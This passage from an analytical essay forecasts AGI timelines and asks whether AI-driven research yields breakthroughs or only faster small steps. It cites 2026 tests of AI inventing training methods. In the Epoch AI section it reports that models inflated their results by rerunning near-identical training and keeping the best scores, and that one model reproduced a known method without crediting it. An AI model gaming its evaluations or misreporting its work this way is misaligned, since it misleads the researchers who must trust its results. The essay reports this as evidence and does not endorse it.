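It doesn't matter when the stall happens, because the total wait is 2.8 years plus the length of the stall. The chance of AGI within t years, once t is at least 2.8, is therefore:

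chance = 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−(t − 2.8)/4))

For the trend to reach its target within five years, any stall must last no more than 2.2 years. The chance that a stall ends by then is 1 − e^(−0.55), or about 42%, so the overall chance of reaching the target in five years is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 77%. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of a stall and the number of discoveries needed to end it.

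| Chance of a stall | Discoveries needed to end it | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 2.8 years | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 1 | 2.8 years | 77% | 93% |
| 40% | 3 | 2.8 years | 61% | 71% |
| 70% | 1 | 4.1 years | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 3 | 10.2 years | 31% | 49% |
| 100% | 3 | 13.5 years | 2% | 27% |

If the chance of a stall is below 50%, the median is the same as in a pure trend forecast, however many discoveries might be missing. Two forecasters could therefore report the same median and disagree greatly about how likely AGI is to take more than ten years. If the chance of a stall is 70%, the number of missing discoveries changes the median by six years.

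The required increase is uncertain too. If the 40% forecaster thinks a thousandfold and a millionfold increase are equally likely to be needed, the chance of AGI within five years falls from 77% to 38%, because the larger increase takes 5.6 years even without a stall. The chance within ten years falls only from 93% to 90%. Over ten years, the possibility of several missing discoveries matters much more than a thousandfold error in the required increase.

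The chance of a stall is the hardest number to justify. The AI Futures forecasters use a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under one formula that fits this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + t) chance of lasting another t. METR's record goes back about seven years, so its trend has a 7 / 9.8, or 71%, chance of lasting another 2.8 years and a 29% chance of breaking before then. The forecaster then has to add the chance that the trend continues but doesn't lead to AGI, which can't be estimated from the length of the record. The 40% in the example includes 11 percentage points for this, and someone who finds Yudkowsky's objection convincing would add far more.

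The estimate should cover only discoveries beyond the usual number, because the past trend already reflects the usual ones. A shortcut would make the date earlier. If the chance of a discovery that leads directly to AGI is 5% each year, the chance of one within the 2.8 years is 13%.

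## Can AI that does research produce breakthroughs, or only faster small steps?

A forecaster who counts breakthroughs assumes a rate of discovery, and one who extrapolates a trend assumes a rate of growth. Both rates are estimated from years when people did almost all the research. AI systems now do part of it, and they could raise one rate without raising the other. Agents that only tune settings and write code faster would make efficiency grow faster but would not bring a missing discovery any closer.

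The combined forecast from the last section shows how much this matters. Take the forecaster who sees a 70% chance that the trend stalls until researchers make three discoveries, which arrive every four years on average:

| What AI speeds up | Time for the thousandfold increase | Average gap between discoveries | Chance of AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 years | 4 years | 49% |
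| Growth along the trend | 1.4 years | 4 years | 56% |
| The rate of discovery | 2.8 years | 2 years | 79% |
| Both | 1.4 years | 2 years | 86% |

Doubling the rate of discovery matters far more for this forecaster than doubling the pace of the trend, but only the trend matters for a forecaster who sees no chance of a stall.

### Epoch AI's invention test

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model learns only from the score each attempt gets, although a failed program usually also produces an error message. SDPO shows the model this feedback, then trains it to respond without the feedback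 as it would have with it.

The test had three steps:

1. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access.
2. Each model had to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one. It had to come up with the ideas, implement them, analyse the results and try again.
3. Epoch AI compared each model's improvement with SDPO's.

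GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten such runs typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a useless change can look like progress.

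The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but dropped it after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

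SDPO is a much smaller step than the Transformer, so this result is evidence against current models making large discoveries in machine learning on their own. But SDPO is only one method, and Epoch AI chose it knowing that it had worked. Many human teams given the same problem and budget would probably fail too. Owen and Bye also think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

A company could make up for a low success rate by running many attempts, if it could tell which ones had worked. Suppose one attempt in 200 produces a real advance and a tenth of the failures are falsely reported as successes. A thousand attempts would then produce 5 advances and about 100 false claims, and researchers would have to check all 105 or so results to find the real advances.

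### Open-ended research

Epoch AI's models had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and asked each paper's authors to review the agents' answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

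The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and separate credit for experiments. They did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the researchers' collaborators, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after testing them on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent. Other AI systems, acting as reviewers, identified many of the flaws that the human experts later named, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

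Agents that work this way are especially unlikely to make large discoveries. They started with their most ambitious idea, abandoned it after a weak test, and settled for a safer and less interesting one. In a field where a few rare ideas supply most of the gains, that habit would greatly slow progress.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the answers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to inflate results. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence went against.

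METR found a similar weakness in November 2026 when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a test requires deciding what is worth measuring, and a computer can't easily check that decision.

### Evidence of large contributions

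Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI already does much of the company's research work. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to an October 2026 securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

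Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of a project. If coding took half of a project's time and became 45 times faster, the project would take about 51% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/45), making it about twice as fast. The gain could be larger if researchers switched to projects that need more code.

To look for the effect on progress itself, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data on benchmarks and compute. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing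 the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't fully check this because, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), to forecast fully automated AI research in 2027.

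If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Efficiency gains depend on experiments as well as researchers' work. If both matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
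3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the speed-up has to be about tenfold.

The illustrative growth rates used earlier give a slightly higher result for the first step. Doubling the pace of twelvefold annual growth means growing 144-fold (12²) a year. If training compute still grows fourfold a year, efficiency has to grow 36-fold instead of threefold, which is 3.3 times as fast on a log scale.

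Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs doubled, progress would double, and labour would account for only 55% of the acceleration. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the growth in research compute is included.

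Neither calculation shows how large the individual discoveries were. Twice as many small improvements or one major new method could double the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the public evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Trend forecasters can use the doubling without knowing its cause, but forecasters who count breakthroughs can't tell from it whether to raise their estimated rate.

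### From mathematics to training methods

AI has made at least one discovery in mathematics that would belong on almost any list of breakthroughs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The local smoothing conjecture implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture only in 2025.

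The proof makes it hard to argue that AI can only produce small steps. Still, mathematics differs from research on training methods in ways that favour AI. Experts had already stated the conjecture precisely, while a researcher trying to improve training has to decide which problem to work on. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version existed a day later. But a training method can only be tested with expensive runs whose scores vary by chance, and one that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

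The proof is therefore better evidence about machine learning problems that have a clear measure of success. One such problem is how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its supervisor. Anthropic scored solutions on a scale where 0 meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

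The comparison favours the agents, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and the agents worked for 800 hours in total. Even so, closing almost the whole gap is a large improvement on that problem. Epoch AI's models also had a clear score to improve but did worse, so having one isn't enough by itself. They may have done worse partly because they had to beat a strong method, while the known methods in Anthropic's experiment left most of the gap open.

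### The software feedback loop

If AI could do all AI research, better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose that the number of chips is fixed and that AI does all the research. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research done per day, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. It therefore takes this many times as long:

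2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and below 1 each is slower. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
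| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 1.59 | 86 years |

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that, based on estimates from past algorithmic research, the value could be below 1, but there is a good chance that it is higher. The article also cites Tom Davidson's March 2025 estimate, which allows for other limits on the loop. He thought the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten.

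Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 because researchers have to divide one uncertain growth rate by another. Forethought's notes give efficiency doubling times of 7 months with growing compute and 13 months with fixed compute, or 1.7 and 0.92 doublings a year. If total research effort doubled every year, r would be 1.7 by the first measure and 0.92 by the second. If effort tripled every year, r would be 1.1 by the first and 0.58 by the second.

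The lower values of r may be more relevant, because compute would grow slowly during a fast software loop. In its September 2026 essay on data, Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if compute stayed constant, which would halve r and could prevent the loop from accelerating. In the table, halving r from 1.2 to 0.6 increases the time from three years to 86.

Scale-dependent improvements can also support the opposite conclusion. Forethought's notes suggest that each level of compute opens up a new pool of possible discoveries. If so, a loop that began with training runs of 10^32 FLOP might produce far more discoveries than the past rate implies.

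This also affects how big AI's discoveries would be. Agents short of compute would have to test most ideas in small models and could overlook those whose benefits depend on scale. Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning may be an example, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. Small tests would still have revealed the Transformer's advantage, since according to Forethought it was already about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times at 10^17.

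### Would a shortage of data stop the loop?

Forethought argues in its September essay that data shortages would slow the loop without stopping it. Better software gets the same performance from less compute and data, so the loop doesn't need an ever larger supply of text. Researchers can also reuse data in many experiments.

New discoveries would still have a drawback, which the essay calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people have written. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. Models learn poorly from a few examples, so they might be worse than people at using their own invention until they had generated enough material to learn from.

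Small refinements of the Transformer would largely avoid this tax, so AI companies might prefer them even when a new design had more potential. Forethought notes that passing over promising techniques would also slow progress.

The human-quality ceiling on data would add a second delay. Forethought replies that both problems lengthen each successive step by about the same proportion. If r is 1.2 and every step takes 50% longer, the thousandfold improvement takes 4.7 years instead of 3.1, but each step is still faster than the last. According to the essay, it would be surprising if data problems more than doubled the length of the loop.

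This depends on the handicap staying about the same. If each new method were further from anything people had written about, the handicap could grow with every step and cancel the acceleration. The essay also assumes that AI will make discoveries as large as mixture of experts, and probably as large as the Transformer. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues give little sign that models could do this in 2026.

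### What would favour each answer

Within machine learning, the public evidence from 2026 fits faster small steps better than new discoveries. The following results would strengthen or weaken that reading:

| Evidence | Would favour faster small steps | Would favour new discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Further invention tests | Models reuse known methods and achieve part of the human gain | Models match the human gain with a method they had not seen |
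| Open-ended research questions | Engineering improves, but experts still reject the answers | Experts accept the answers or use them in their own work |
| AI's contributions inside companies | Many changes, each saving a little compute | A new method that other developers adopt widely, as happened with Muon |
| Tests at larger scale | The gains stay constant or shrink | The gains grow with compute |
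| New abilities | Scores rise mainly on checkable tasks | AI research leads to continual learning or learning from few examples |

Companies could provide better evidence by recording whether a person or a model proposed each successful idea, because a model that writes all the code for a person's idea has not made the discovery. Independent tests will need a steady supply of unpublished methods, because published ones soon enter models' training data. SDPO, for example, appeared in January 2026 and was in the newest models' data by October.
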